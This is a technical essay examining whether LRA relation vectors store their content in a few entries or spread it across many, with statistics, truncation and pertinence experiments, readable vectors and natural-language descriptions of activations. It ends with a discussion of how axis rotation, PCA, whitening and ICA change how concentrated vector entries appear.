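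Pairing matters most when the question set is small. Card and colleagues define power as the probability that a test detects a real difference, and note that researchers commonly treat 80% as the minimum. With 374 questions, Fisher's test would need a real loss of about ten points to reach that minimum. It would detect a real loss of five points only about a quarter of the time. If the two runs agreed on 80% of the questions, McNemar's test would detect the same five-point loss a little over half the time.

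Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, reached a similar view of a close relative of Fisher's test that compares two proportions as if they came from separate samples. The test had low power in his experiments with real learning algorithms, and he recommended McNemar's test for programs that need too much computation to run more than once. LRA took almost nine days to answer the SAT questions, so it is arguably such a program. Dietterich also points out that McNemar's test doesn't account for how the results would vary with different training data. Both of Turney's runs used the same collection of web pages, so neither test can show how far the result would carry over to vectors from another corpus.

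The missing count also limits what the scores can show. Turney wanted to know which patterns explain LRA's choices, including its 160 mistakes. A truncated program could get 192 questions right while giving different answers from full LRA on many others. The most direct measure would be how often the two programs choose the same answer, right or wrong. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* provides the raw score of each of its 19 models on every item, so anyone can calculate such agreement.

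The choice of test again threatens Turney's broader reading less than it seems to. If another test showed a significant loss at N=300, it would mean that even 300 entries leave out something LRA uses, which would support the view that the content is distributed. It would, however, count against the practical claim that the top 300 patterns are enough.

### How much of the spread comes from smoothing?

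Turney truncated the vectors after SVD had smoothed them, and smoothing itself spreads content over more entries. Each smoothed row is the raw row projected onto 300 directions:

$$\hat{x}=x\,V_kV_k^{T}.$$

Every entry of $\hat{x}$ is therefore a weighted sum of all the entries of $x$. A pattern that never occurred with a word pair can still get a sizeable value because it occurred with similar pairs.

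Suppose a matrix has two columns, for "X carves the Y" and "X shapes the Y", and three rows: mason:stone with entries (2, 0), carpenter:wood with (0, 2), and sculptor:marble with (2, 2). The strongest direction in this matrix gives both patterns equal weight. Smoothing the matrix by keeping only that direction turns both mason:stone and carpenter:wood into (1, 1). Before smoothing, the largest entry of mason:stone has 100% of the squared length, and its cosine with carpenter:wood is 0. After smoothing, each entry has 50% of the squared length, and the cosine is 1. The same operation makes the two pairs comparable and their content less concentrated.

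In LRA, smoothing fills in the most cells for rare pairs. Quart:export, an alternate that LRA rejected, occurs in only seven short phrases, so its raw row could have had at most 56 nonzero entries out of 8,000.

LRA also does fairly well without SVD smoothing, answering 198 questions correctly and 172 incorrectly and skipping four. Smoothed vectors truncated to 1,000 entries had the same totals, although the individual answers may differ. An average row of the raw matrix has only about 460 nonzero entries, so the unsmoothed vectors reached the same score with fewer entries. Smoothing therefore very likely produced part of the long tail in Turney's results.

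Truncation after smoothing may also underestimate what the kept entries contain. A smoothed row is a combination of 300 fixed directions, so it has 300 unknown coefficients. Any 300 of its entries provide 300 linear equations for those coefficients, and if the equations are independent, one can solve them and calculate the other 7,700 entries exactly. In principle, a few hundred exact entries thus contain all the information in the vector. Turney's test replaces the missing entries with zeros instead of calculating them, so its score at N=300 measures how well the cosine works without them. (That SVD kept 300 directions and that Turney's dividing line fell at 300 entries appears to be a coincidence.)

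Experiments with word vectors suggest that truncating before smoothing can give quite different results. In *Improving Distributional Semantic Vectors through Context Selection and Normalisation*, Polajnar and Clark (2014) built vectors for single words from a 1.7-billion-word copy of Wikipedia. Each vector had 10,000 entries, each measuring how strongly the word was associated with one nearby context word. They truncated the vectors as Turney had done, but without smoothing them first. They compared the cosines with human ratings of word similarity, using 2,000 rated word pairs to choose N and another 1,000 to test it.

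| How the counts were weighted | Entries kept, at most | Correlation with ratings, full vectors | Correlation with ratings, truncated vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test weighting | 140 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Positive pointwise mutual information | 240 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Raw counts | 20 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Truncation improved all three kinds of vector. The first two weightings compare how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Applying SVD after truncation worked at least as well as applying it to the full vectors. Turney and Pantel had already recommended something similar to save computing time, noting that setting low-weighted entries to zero loses "little discriminative power".

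The two results may differ because SVD changes what the small entries contain. In an unsmoothed vector, many of them probably reflect accidental co-occurrences, so removing them reduces noise. SVD has already discarded much of that noise, so truncating a smoothed vector mainly removes useful information. However, Polajnar and Clark studied word meanings, and relations between words may behave differently. Rating similarity is also a more forgiving task than choosing among five word pairs that test writers designed to be confusing.

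Truncating the rows of the raw matrix would settle the matter for LRA. Every column in that matrix already has a named pattern, so Turney could have truncated the rows directly and compared the scores with the full raw vectors' 52.9%. If ten or thirty raw entries had come close to that score, the case for distributed content would have depended mostly on the smoothing.

Turney has two good replies. LRA uses smoothed vectors to make the choices he wanted to explain, so those were the right vectors to test. There is also evidence for distributed content that does not involve smoothing. Without SVD or near-synonyms, LRA scored 47.6% with its 4,000 automatically chosen patterns, while the older method with 64 hand-picked joining terms scored 38.5% on the same corpus. LRA's patterns include 50 of the 64 terms, or 60 counting wildcard matches. Turney concluded that the improvement came from having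 more patterns, not better ones. If a few patterns carried most of the content, the 64 terms, which include well-known ones like "such as", should have scored higher.

### Are the 8,000 entries separate pieces of evidence?

Counting entries treats each one as a separate piece of evidence, but LRA's patterns overlap by design, since the wildcards let a single phrase add to several columns. The raw counts for quart:volume show how much of a row can consist of such overlaps. "Quart in volume" occurs four times, while the pattern that allows any two words between *quart* and *volume* has a count of 19. With the words in the other order, "volume in quart" has 10 and the two-wildcard pattern has 16. The wildcard patterns have the highest counts here, although they reveal only that two words stood in between. (The entropy weighting probably reduces their influence.)

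Some of the 300 patterns that Turney thought necessary may therefore be variants of one another. Grouping them by the phrases they came from would leave fewer items to read, though nobody knows how many fewer.

Turney's experiments with the number of patterns also suggest that the patterns overlap a good deal in the information they carry. When he cut the patterns from 4,000 to 1,000 and rebuilt the vectors, LRA still scored 55.3%, with three fewer correct answers. With 3,000 patterns it scored 57.8%, slightly more than with 4,000. None of these differences was significant. He also tried several ways of choosing the patterns, which made little difference. If each pattern had carried unique information, removing three quarters of them should have lowered the score more.

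Such duplication is compatible with a distributed representation, which may well hold the same information in many places, but it changes how to interpret a loss from truncation. When Turney removed patterns from the whole matrix, every word pair kept the same columns. Top-N truncation lets each pair keep different columns, so two pairs may lose the entries they share. The 2,000 columns left after he cut the patterns to 1,000 scored the same as the 3,000 largest entries of each full vector. Separating these effects requires controls, such as deleting random entries.

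### Did truncation disable part of LRA?

Truncating the vectors also affects LRA's filter for alternates, because the filter uses the cosine of the original pairs as its threshold.

If the truncated vectors of the two original pairs have no nonzero positions in common, their cosine is 0. Cosines between vectors with no negative entries can't be below 0, so all sixteen combinations pass the filter. The average then includes poor alternates such as pumping:volume, which the filter would normally exclude. With full vectors, removing the filter lowered LRA's score by 15.7 points, more than the 11.4 points lost by truncating to ten entries. Failure of the filter on many questions could therefore in principle account for the whole loss at N=10, even if the ten entries contained most of the meaning.

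This explanation becomes less convincing as N grows. The many matches at N=1 show that word pairs often share their largest entries, so by N=100 the original pairs should rarely have a cosine of exactly 0. LRA still scored only 47.6% at N=100. The filter could still fail in subtler ways, because any error in the original cosine changes which alternates LRA includes.

Turney could have avoided the problem by using the full vectors to decide which alternates to include and the truncated vectors only to calculate the average. Alternatively, he could have left out the alternates and compared the results with 49.5%, the score of LRA without near-synonyms.

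The alternates also make "the top 300 patterns" ambiguous, because 300 is the number of entries Turney kept in each vector, and a person might need to read more or fewer patterns to follow a single answer. One question involves four versions of the stem and twenty versions of the choices, and each of these 24 vectors has its own 300 largest entries, so a person might have to read as many as 7,200 entries. But only entries kept in both vectors contribute to their cosine. If two vectors each kept 300 of 8,000 entries at random, they would share only about 11. Real vectors presumably share many more, but the number of patterns that decide a comparison could well be below 300.

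### Does "largest" include large negative entries?

Top-N truncation usually keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, but Turney writes that he selected "the N largest values", which appears to mean the highest signed values. If so, he removed all the negative entries that smoothing introduces, unless a vector had fewer than N positive ones.

The difference is probably minor here. Raw entries are never negative, so a negative smoothed entry differs from its raw value by at least its own absolute value. The squares of all the negative entries in the matrix therefore add up to at most the total squared error of the smoothing, which SVD minimizes for the chosen rank. Turney also never observed a negative cosine in his experiments.

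The score at N=3,000 also supports this. If he did select by signed value, any vector with at least 3,000 positive entries kept only the 3,000 largest of them and lost all its negative entries. Yet LRA answered only three fewer questions correctly. More than three answers could have changed, since gains and losses cancel in the total. The choice between signed and absolute value could matter more at small N, where a large negative entry might have ranked among the top ten by absolute value.

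### How many patterns does one question need?

The scores in Turney's table are averages over all 374 questions, but his conclusion is about "a typical SAT analogy question". An average can approach its final value slowly either because every question needs many patterns or because most questions need very few and a minority need thousands.

A rough calculation suggests that the second explanation deserves attention. It assumes, for simplicity, that a question LRA answers correctly at some N stays correct at every larger N. Of the 210 questions that full LRA got right, 114 would then already be right with one entry per vector, so the median question would need only one entry. Some of those 114 answers must have been lucky guesses, and allowing for luck at a rate of one in five raises the median to three entries. On the same assumption, 18 of the 210 questions, or about 9%, would need more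 than 300 entries.

The assumption is certainly too simple. Adding entries can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and such reversals aren't visible in the table because it shows only net gains. The questions also differ in difficulty: full LRA scored 61.1% on the 190 questions from official exams and 51.1% on the other 184. To find how many entries a typical question needs, Turney would have had to record, for each question, the smallest N from which the answer no longer changes, and then look at the distribution of those numbers.

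A truncated vector can also give the same answer as the full vector without explaining why the full vector gives it. At N=1, LRA may choose the right pair because that pair's largest entry happens to match the stem's, while full LRA chooses it because of a hundred small agreements. The one matching pattern would then be a poor explanation of full LRA's choice. This is the strongest point in favour of Turney's higher figure. A good explanation should account for the margin between the chosen pair and its rivals, which may require more entries than ranking the right pair first. But his test counted correct answers and did not measure margins, so it cannot show how many entries such an explanation would need.

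Turney also ran the test on only one task. LRA can classify noun phrases by relation too, for example by labelling the laser in "laser printer" as an instrument. For each of 600 phrases, LRA found the most similar of the other 599 and copied its label, which was correct 39.8% of the time when there were 30 possible labels. This task might need more entries than choosing among five answers, because finding the nearest of 599 phrases could require finer distinctions. It might instead need fewer entries, because any phrase with the right label will do.

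In the same paper, Turney reported promising early results from an extension of LRA that would use a single pattern, rather than 300, to explain why one choice is better than another. The extension would select the pattern by how well it expresses the relation, because the size of a pattern's entry had proved a poor indicator of this.

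## If the largest entries do not name the relation, what does?

Turney's *Expressing Implicit Semantic Relations without Supervision*, also from 2006, presents this extension in full. It reverses a technique from 1992, when Marti Hearst showed that searching text for "Y such as the X" finds pairs in which X is a kind of Y, because phrases like "bird such as the ostrich" fit the pattern. Turney wanted to start from ostrich:bird and find the pattern. Finding candidates was easy, but ranking them was hard. In his corpus of 50 billion words, ostrich:bird produces 516 patterns with *ostrich* first and 452 with *bird* first, and most of them reveal little about ostriches or birds.

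### Pertinence

Turney ranked the patterns by what he called pertinence. To calculate how pertinent a pattern is to ostrich:bird, one takes the word pairs that typically occur with the pattern and checks how similar their relations are to that of ostrich:bird. For a pair $j$ and a pattern $P$,

$$\text{pertinence}(j,P)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(k\mid P)\,\cos(r_j,r_k),$$

where $r_j$ and $r_k$ are the smoothed LRA vectors of pairs $j$ and $k$, and $p(k\mid P)$ is the probability that a pair drawn at random from those that fit the pattern is pair $k$. Pertinence is thus a weighted average of cosines, in which the most typical pairs count most.

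The obvious estimate of $p(k\mid P)$ is pair $k$'s share of all the pattern's occurrences. Turney instead calculated how much of each pair's own text the pattern accounts for, and then applied Bayes' theorem on the assumption that all pairs are equally probable beforehand. If $f_{k,P}$ is the number of times pair $k$ occurs with pattern $P$, then

$$p(P\mid k)=\frac{f_{k,P}}{\sum_{Q}f_{k,Q}},\qquad p(k\mid P)=\frac{p(P\mid k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}p(P\mid j)}.$$

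Turney describes this as a form of smoothing. It also stops common pairs from dominating. Suppose one pair occurs 1,000 times in the corpus and another 20 times, and each occurs ten times with the same pattern. Simple counting treats both as equally typical of the pattern. Turney's estimate gives the rarer pair 98% of the probability, because half of its occurrences have this pattern, compared with 1% of the common pair's.

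Ambiguous patterns have low pertinence. Turney (2008), in *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine*, gives the example of "Y from X", which can express a cause, as in "sick from bacteria", or an origin, as in "oranges from Spain". If half of the pattern's probability fell on pairs that have a cosine of 0.8 with the given pair, and half on pairs with a cosine of 0.1, its pertinence would be 0.45. A pattern that occurred only with the first group would score 0.8. Several patterns can also express the same relation, such as "X causes Y", "Y due to X" and "Y because of X". Turney hypothesizes that the whole distribution of patterns identifies a relation reliably, although no single pattern does. If so, large entries are likely to be poor labels even in a vector that represents the relation well.

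### From ostrich:bird to lion:cat

The program builds its matrix much as LRA does, but it omits the near-synonyms and uses a larger pool of patterns to improve the chance of including a good one. The SAT questions produced 1.7 million distinct patterns. Turney kept the 42,032 that appeared in at least ten pattern lists (each pair has two lists, one for each order of its words), which gives 84,064 columns instead of LRA's 8,000. The program computes cosines from the smoothed matrix and probabilities from the raw counts. It calculates pertinence only for patterns that occur with the pair in the corpus, so smoothing cannot introduce unsupported patterns.

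Each pair ends up with two ranked lists, again one for each order. Turney found that a pattern's rank was a more reliable guide to its importance than the pertinence value itself. These are the two highest-ranking patterns in each list for ostrich:bird and lion:cat:

| Word pair | Patterns with X first | Patterns with Y first |
|---|---|---|
| ostrich:bird | "X is the largest Y", "X is \* largest Y" | "Y such as the X", "Y such \* the X" |
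| lion:cat | "X lion Y", "X are large Y" | "Y such as the X", "Y and mountain X" |

The pattern "is the largest", which Turney had failed to find among the large entries, comes first here. The list for lion:cat also reflects the fact that lions are large cats but not the largest.

"X lion Y", however, makes no sense as a description of lions and cats, and Turney calls it anomalous. The formula may be partly responsible, because the sum includes the pair itself, whose cosine with itself is 1. A pattern that is typical of lion:cat and hardly any other pair is therefore pertinent to lion:cat, whatever it means.

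For the pattern "Y such as the X", the most typical pair is heart:organ, with 49% of the probability, followed by dodo:bird (9%), elbow:joint (6%), ostrich:bird itself (6%) and semaphore:signal (4%). Nearly half of the pattern's weight for ostrich:bird therefore depends on the cosine between ostrich:bird and heart:organ.

To answer an SAT question, the program finds the patterns that the stem shares with each choice and averages each pattern's rank in the stem's list and the choice's list. It picks the choice with the lowest average for any single pattern. Ostrich:bird and lion:cat share 146 patterns, most of them uninformative, but "Y such as the X" is first in both lists, which gives it the best possible score, 1.0. The best score among the other four choices is 13.5, for "X are the only Y".

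### Does pertinence work better than size?

Turney ran the same procedure with other rankings, including one by the size of the pattern's entry in the smoothed LRA vector. All the rankings ordered the same sets of patterns. He reports an F score, the harmonic mean of the percentage correct among the questions answered and the percentage correct among all 374. All the methods skipped the same 15 questions.

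| How the program ranks patterns | Correct answers | F |
|---|---|---|
| Pertinence | 200 | 54.6 |
| Weighted count (log and entropy, before smoothing) | 156 | 42.6 |
| Typicality of the pair for the pattern, $p(k\mid P)$ | 143 | 39.0 |
| Size of the smoothed LRA entry | 129 | 35.2 |
| Random order | 97 | 26.4 |
| Raw count | 65 | 17.7 |
| Full LRA, for comparison (no ranking) | 210 | 56.4 |

The random ranking beats the 20% expected from guessing because the stem usually shares more patterns with the right answer than with the wrong ones, and the lowest of many random numbers tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. This makes it a fairer baseline than guessing. Ranking by raw count does even worse than the random ranking, probably because the most common patterns occur with almost every word pair.

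Ranking patterns by the size of their smoothed entries achieves 31% of the improvement over random ranking that pertinence does, so size helps somewhat but is a poor guide. Ranking by the weighted counts before smoothing, which are also entry sizes, achieves 57%. This suggests that smoothing makes individual entries less informative while making whole vectors easier to compare. The values that smoothing puts in empty cells can't explain the difference, since every method ranked only patterns that occur with the pair.

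Turney repeated the comparison on the 600 noun phrases, such as "flu virus", using the five relation classes of causality, time, space, participation and quality. He again gave each phrase its nearest neighbour's label, but now measured the distance between two phrases by the average rank of their best shared pattern. Pertinence had an F of 50.2, smoothed entries 34.8, a random order 19.2 and full LRA 54.6. The weighted counts scored 34.1, about the same as the smoothed entries, so this test does not support the suggestion that smoothing harms individual entries. But pertinence still beat size by about as much as before.

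The winning patterns are often easy to read. Among the best shared patterns, the most frequent for causality was "Y \* causes X", as with a virus that causes a cold, and the most frequent for quality was "Y made of X", as with a coin made of copper. The most frequent for space was less obvious, "X \* \* terrestrial Y", with "aquatic mammal" as the example pair. Turney judged all of them appropriate, but he did not ask other people to rate them. The scores therefore show that pertinent patterns are useful for choosing answers, but not that they describe the relations well. On one SAT question, for example, the program chose the wrong answer because of "Y powered \* \* X", which Turney still considered a plausible pattern.

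### Can one pattern replace the vector?

Pertinence and full LRA did not differ by a statistically significant amount on either task. To see why the program chose lion:cat, a person has to read one pattern, or five to compare all the choices, instead of the 300 suggested by Turney's truncation test. This looks like strong evidence that a small part of the vector is enough, provided its entries are selected by something other than their size.

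But the program needs the whole vectors to make the selection. Each pertinence value is an average of cosines, and each cosine depends on all the entries of two smoothed vectors. Ranking by typicality alone, without the cosines, gave 57 fewer correct answers. The cosines include the one that LRA itself would use to answer the question. All the stems and choices are in the matrix, so a shared pattern's pertinence to ostrich:bird includes the cosine between ostrich:bird and lion:cat, weighted by how typical lion:cat is of the pattern. Some of the program's success may therefore come from LRA's own answer, which affects the final score through the ranking. Leaving each question's own pairs out of the average would show how much.

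LRA without near-synonyms is also a fairer comparison than full LRA, since the pertinence program does not use near-synonyms. It got 49.5% of the questions right, while the pertinence program got 53.5%. The difference is too small to be significant, and it may be due to the pertinence program's larger pool of patterns. We do not have a score for comparing the pertinence program's own vectors by cosine, which we would need to measure how much accuracy, if any, is lost by reducing each comparison to one pattern.

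A pattern can describe a relation well without explaining why a program chose an answer. "Y such as the X" is a good description of what ostrich:bird and lion:cat have in common, but LRA did not choose lion:cat because of that pattern alone, and the pattern may have contributed very little to the cosine. Turney's summary is compatible with this. He calls LRA a "black box" and presents pertinence as a way to take an opaque measure of similarity and find patterns that express the relation. On that reading, pertinence explains what the vector represents, but the information in the vector is still spread across many entries.

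### Reading the entries that two vectors share

A more direct way to explain a cosine is to look at the products that add up to it. Levy and Goldberg (2014) did this with vectors for single words in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*. They counted which words occur up to two places before or after each word in Wikipedia, so each entry stands for one neighbouring word in one position. The entry's value is its positive pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the two words occur together to how often they would by chance, or zero if that logarithm is negative.

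The vector for *king* has 51,409 nonzero entries. The three largest belong to "Tut", "Jeongjo" and "Adulyadej", all parts of the names of monarchs. These words are relevant, but few people would guess the meaning of *king* from them. Pointwise mutual information gives high values to rare words that occur almost exclusively with one other word, so the largest entries tend to be obscure associations.

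Levy and Goldberg then multiplied two words' vectors entry by entry and looked at the largest products. For *yen* and *ruble*, these include "devalue", "banknote" and "denominated". For *Berlin* and *Canberra*, they include "embassy" and "consulate-general", but also "hotshots". For *woman* and *queen*, they are mostly for the names of obscure queens and noblewomen, such as Adeliza and Estrid. When Levy and Goldberg sorted the same shared entries by how common they are, they found "she", "her" and a long list of women's names. As with pertinence, reordering the entries made information they already contained readable to a person.

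These readings have two limits. First, Levy and Goldberg inspected a handful of examples and did not score them. Second, the products show what two words have in common, which Levy and Goldberg call an aspect, rather than how the words are related. In man:woman::king:queen, "female" is what *woman* shares with *queen*, while the relation between *man* and *woman* is a difference. Reading a relation from such vectors requires combining several comparisons.

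Levy and Goldberg's analysis of analogies makes that combination explicit. The usual method looks for the word $x$ whose vector has the highest cosine with woman − man + king. If all the word vectors have length one, this gives the same answer as maximizing

$$\cos(x,\text{king})-\cos(x,\text{man})+\cos(x,\text{woman}).$$

The offset method scores each candidate word by adding its similarities to *king* and *woman* and subtracting its similarity to *man*. One large term can outweigh the others. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the method ranks Mosul (0.244) above Iraq (0.217), because Mosul's greater similarity to Baghdad outweighs Iraq's greater similarity to England. Multiplying the two positive terms and dividing by the negative one puts Iraq first.

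The change matters a lot for the readable vectors. The table compares them with dense word2vec vectors, which have 600 unnamed axes, on two collections, MSR (8,000 grammatical analogies) and Google (19,544 mixed ones).

| Vectors and method | MSR | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Readable entries, adding | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| Readable entries, multiplying | 56.8% | 68.2% |
| word2vec, adding | 54.0% | 62.7% |
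| word2vec, multiplying | 59.1% | 66.7% |

With the better method, vectors with named entries do about as well as dense ones, so accuracy on these questions does not require unreadable axes. But the readable vectors are very long, and the median word has 415 nonzero entries.

Levy and Goldberg also noticed that relations differ in how concentrated their evidence is. A few common words distinguish *walk* from *walking*. "Will" comes before *walk* but never before *walking*, and forms of "be" do the opposite. Evidence about meaning is spread over many more words. They suspected that this difference makes verb endings harder to capture. The program chose the right verb with the wrong ending more than ten times as often as it chose the right ending on the wrong verb. Concentration can therefore be a disadvantage when a cosine is taken over thousands of entries, because the other entries easily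 outweigh the few important ones.

*ICA Lens* (2026) reads the word vectors of a recent language model, Qwen 3.5 2B, in a similar way after applying independent component analysis. *Father* and *mother*, for example, share a component labelled "Parent". The paper argues that reducing a relation to a single offset can hide such structure.

### Pair vectors whose axes have no names

Most later methods for representing word pairs gave up named entries because LRA has no vector for two words that never occur near each other. *Neural Latent Relational Analysis to Capture Lexical Semantic Relations* (Washio and Kato, 2018) addressed this with a neural network that computes a pair's vector from the vectors of its two words and their difference. A second network turns each pattern into a vector. Training makes the dot product of a pair and a pattern large if they occur together in the corpus and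 small if they do not.

Washio and Kato tested neural LRA on 69 relations from a 2012 competition in which programs ranked word pairs by how well they exemplify a relation. Neural LRA was 45.3% accurate, compared with 41.5% for LRA and 44.3% for offset vectors. Averaging the scores of neural LRA and the offsets gave 47.5%, which suggests that patterns and offsets contain partly different information. LRA found no patterns for handshake:cordiality, a fair example of a gesture expressing an attitude, and scored it 0. Neural LRA scored it 0.34, but also gave 0.26 to friendliness:wink, which people had rated a very bad example.

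Nobody can look up what the 17th entry of such a vector stands for. In principle, however, one can still ask which patterns have the largest dot products with the vector. Jameel, Bouraoui and Schockaert (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Distributional Relation Vectors*, built this possibility into their method more explicitly. They first trained a vector $\tilde w_j$ and a constant $\tilde b_j$ for every context word $j$. For a word pair $(i,k)$, they then chose the vector $r_{ik}$ that minimizes

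$$\sum_{j}\bigl(r_{ik}\cdot\tilde w_j+\tilde b_j-SI(i,j,k)\bigr)^2,$$

where $SI(i,j,k)$ measures how strongly word $j$ is associated with the pair when it stands between the two words. In the best-performing version, this is the logarithm of how much more often the three words occur together, in that order, than chance would predict. The dot product of $r_{ik}$ with a context word's vector therefore estimates that word's association with the pair. A few hundred unnamed numbers thus encode a list of associations with thousands of named words, and a person can recover an approximate version of the list by calculation.

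Jameel and colleagues gave common words full weight in their pair vectors, although they gave them little in their word vectors. They did this because words like "such" and "as" carry almost no information about single words but a lot about pairs. A classifier that used the pair vectors to recognize further examples of a relation reached an F score of 85.9 on the Google relations, compared with 82.1 using offset vectors. On a harder collection of 36 relations, it scored 24.2 with the pair vectors and 21.5 with offset vectors.

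Other researchers have judged pair vectors only by their usefulness. *pair2vec* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2018) added them to systems for question answering and textual inference. Scores rose by 2.7% on one standard test, 1.3% on another, and 8.8% on a set of inference questions designed to be difficult. These gains indicate that the vectors contain information the systems lacked, but do not show what that information is.

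Relation vectors built with language models no longer have even a link to a list of patterns. In RelBERT, Ushio and colleagues insert the two words into a prompt, run it through the model and average the resulting token vectors into a single relation vector. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), which introduced the method, examines these vectors by listing, for a given pair, the pairs with the most similar vectors out of more than a million. Most of them have the same kind of relation as the given pair. This describes a relation by example, much as an SAT question does, so the reader still has to work out what the examples have in common.

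### Putting the relation into words

A language model can also describe the relation in a sentence. *Open Relation Modeling* (2021) defined this as a task in which a program is given two entities, such as data mining and database, and writes a sentence about how they are related, without choosing from a fixed list of relations. *From Symbolic to Natural-Language Relations* (2026) argues that such descriptions should remain easy to map onto standard relation labels, which would also make them easier to check. But a model can write a fluent sentence about two words from its general knowledge, so the sentence shows what a vector contains only if the model derives it from the vector.

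Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, did this with a technique called Patchscopes. They gave a language model incomplete analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to" and recorded its internal vector at "Jane Austen". They then gave the same model a prompt with three worked examples, including "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", followed by "Persuasion is to" and a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's internal vector with the recorded one and let the model continue. If the continuation contained the correct relation, here "author of", they counted the relation as present in the vector.

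Lee and colleagues compared 500 analogies that the model had completed correctly with 500 that it had got wrong, after confirming that it knew the facts involved in each. Descriptions of the entities were about equally good in both groups, but the correct relation appeared much less often when the analogy had failed. This gap is the best evidence that the wording reflects the recorded vector. The prompt names the other half of the pair, so a model that reads "Persuasion" next to a vector for Jane Austen might infer the relation afresh. If it did only that, one would expect similar results in both groups.

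A newer method needs no worked examples. In a natural language autoencoder, one model turns an internal vector into a passage of English, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from that passage alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied such systems to analogy arithmetic in four language models. They calculated king − man + woman and some 30,000 similar combinations from the Google questions, then checked whether the text generated from each result contained the analogy's fourth word, here *queen*.

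The answer appeared in 80% to 87% of the texts, while the subtracted word almost never did. Association with the other words does not fully explain this, because in cases where the vector for *king* alone never produced *queen*, the combined vector still did so 77% to 82% of the time. However, the experiment tests whether the text names the answer, not whether it names the relation. Blasi Núñez and colleagues point out that if vector arithmetic holds in the system, the offsets king − man and queen − woman should produce similar descriptions. Comparing those descriptions would be a closer test of a relation vector, but they rearranged the equation and tested the fourth word instead.

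A text can reconstruct a vector well and still contain false claims. For several Claude models, the reconstructions account for about 60% to 80% of the variance in the original vectors, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this figure compares vectors rather than claims. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the reconstructed vectors start 22° away from the true ones. Changing a single token of the text turns the reconstruction by 1.6°, but almost at right angles to the existing error, so one false claim in a fluent description increases the total error by only 0.06°. Substituting the description of a different vector increases it by nearly 24°. Reconstruction therefore helps identify which vector a text belongs to, but hardly helps check whether each statement in the text is correct. This is a serious weakness for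 relations, because "X is the largest Y" and "X is the smallest Y" differ by one word.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead checks descriptions by reversing one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. This test also needs a separate check of the facts, since a false claim can also affect the reconstruction.

Another option is to test what a description lets someone do. In instruction induction, a method from 2023 that *Beyond Prediction* (2026) summarizes, a language model sees examples of a task and writes an instruction for it. The instruction passes if following it produces the right outputs for new inputs. The equivalent test for word pairs would derive a description from the vector for mason:stone, show it to a person or program that has not seen the pair, and see whether they choose carpenter:wood over teacher:chalk. Turney's SAT experiment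 tested his patterns in much the same way, except that his program ranked them using the vectors of the stem and the choices.

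## Does the answer depend on the choice of axes?

Turney kept only the largest entries of LRA's vectors, using axes that each correspond to a pattern. The same vectors would have different largest entries on other axes, so whether a vector's content is concentrated in a few entries depends on the choice of axes.

### What rotation changes

A rotation multiplies every vector by a matrix $R$ with $R^TR=I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For any two vectors,

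$$(Rr)\cdot(Rs)=r^TR^TRs=r\cdot s.$$

Rotating the axes does not change dot products, lengths or cosines, so a program that compares full vectors by their cosine gives the same answers before and after.

Rotating the axes changes a vector's entries. For example, a 45° rotation can turn (1, 0) into (0.707, 0.707), which reduces the largest entry's share of the energy from 100% to 50%. With $n$ axes, some rotation spreads a vector with one nonzero entry evenly over all $n$ of them, and some rotation turns any given vector into one with a single nonzero entry. Whether a single vector is concentrated therefore has no answer, because a suitable choice of axes can produce almost any degree of concentration. The question becomes meaningful when the same axes must be used for thousands of vectors.

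Cosines between truncated vectors also depend on the axes. Keeping only the largest entry of (3, 1) and (3, −1) raises their cosine from 0.8 to 1. Rotating the original vectors by 45° gives (1.41, 2.83) and (2.83, 1.41). Their cosine is still 0.8, but their largest entries are now in different positions, so the same truncation lowers it to 0.

Polajnar and Clark nearly demonstrated this with real data. Besides truncating their count vectors, they multiplied them by a random matrix that reduced 10,000 entries to 4,096. This nearly preserves cosines, though it is not an exact rotation. Vectors with at most 140 or 240 nonzero entries ended up with no zeros, yet their correlation with human similarity ratings dropped only slightly.

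### Four ways of choosing axes

The first axis in principal component analysis is the direction in which the vectors vary most. Each later axis is the direction with the most remaining variance that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On these axes, the entries are uncorrelated over the vocabulary. Apart from first subtracting the average vector, the method only rotates the axes.

Whitening also divides each entry by its standard deviation, so that the variance is 1 on every axis. This stretches some directions and shrinks others, which does change the cosines. It also removes the reason for preferring the principal components, because all directions now have the same variance and any rotation of the whitened vectors is still whitened. One option, called ZCA whitening, is to rotate the whitened vectors as close as possible to the original ones, which roughly keeps the original axes.

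Varimax, a method from factor analysis, looks for a rotation that gives each vector a few large entries and many small ones. On whitened vectors, this is almost exactly the same as maximizing the sum of the fourth powers of all entries. A rotation doesn't change the sum of the squares, but the sum of the fourth powers is larger when the entries are more unequal in size. For example, it is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.707, 0.707).

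Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes on which the entries are as independent as possible, so that knowing a word's entry on one axis helps as little as possible in predicting its entries on the others. In practice, ICA programs search for the axes on which the entries are furthest from a normal distribution. They do this because a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution (the central limit theorem). If the entries of a trained vector are mixtures of independent sources, they will look more normal than the sources, so the least normal axes are the best guess at the sources.

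For example, suppose that each of two independent sources is 0 for 90% of words and either 3.16 or −3.16 for the rest, so its variance is 1. Its average fourth power is 10, compared with 3 for a normal distribution with the same variance. Rotating the axes by 45° mixes the two sources. The variance stays at 1, but the average fourth power falls to 6.5, and nonzero entries become almost twice as common. An equal mixture of 300 such sources has an average fourth power of 3.02, almost the same as for a normal distribution.

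The calculation also explains why ICA tends to leave few large entries per vector. A distribution with a high average fourth power has many values near zero and a few extreme ones, so a few entries make up much of a vector's squared length. But ICA doesn't always produce this result. Sources that are always +1 or −1 are also far from normal, and on their axes all entries of a vector are equally large.

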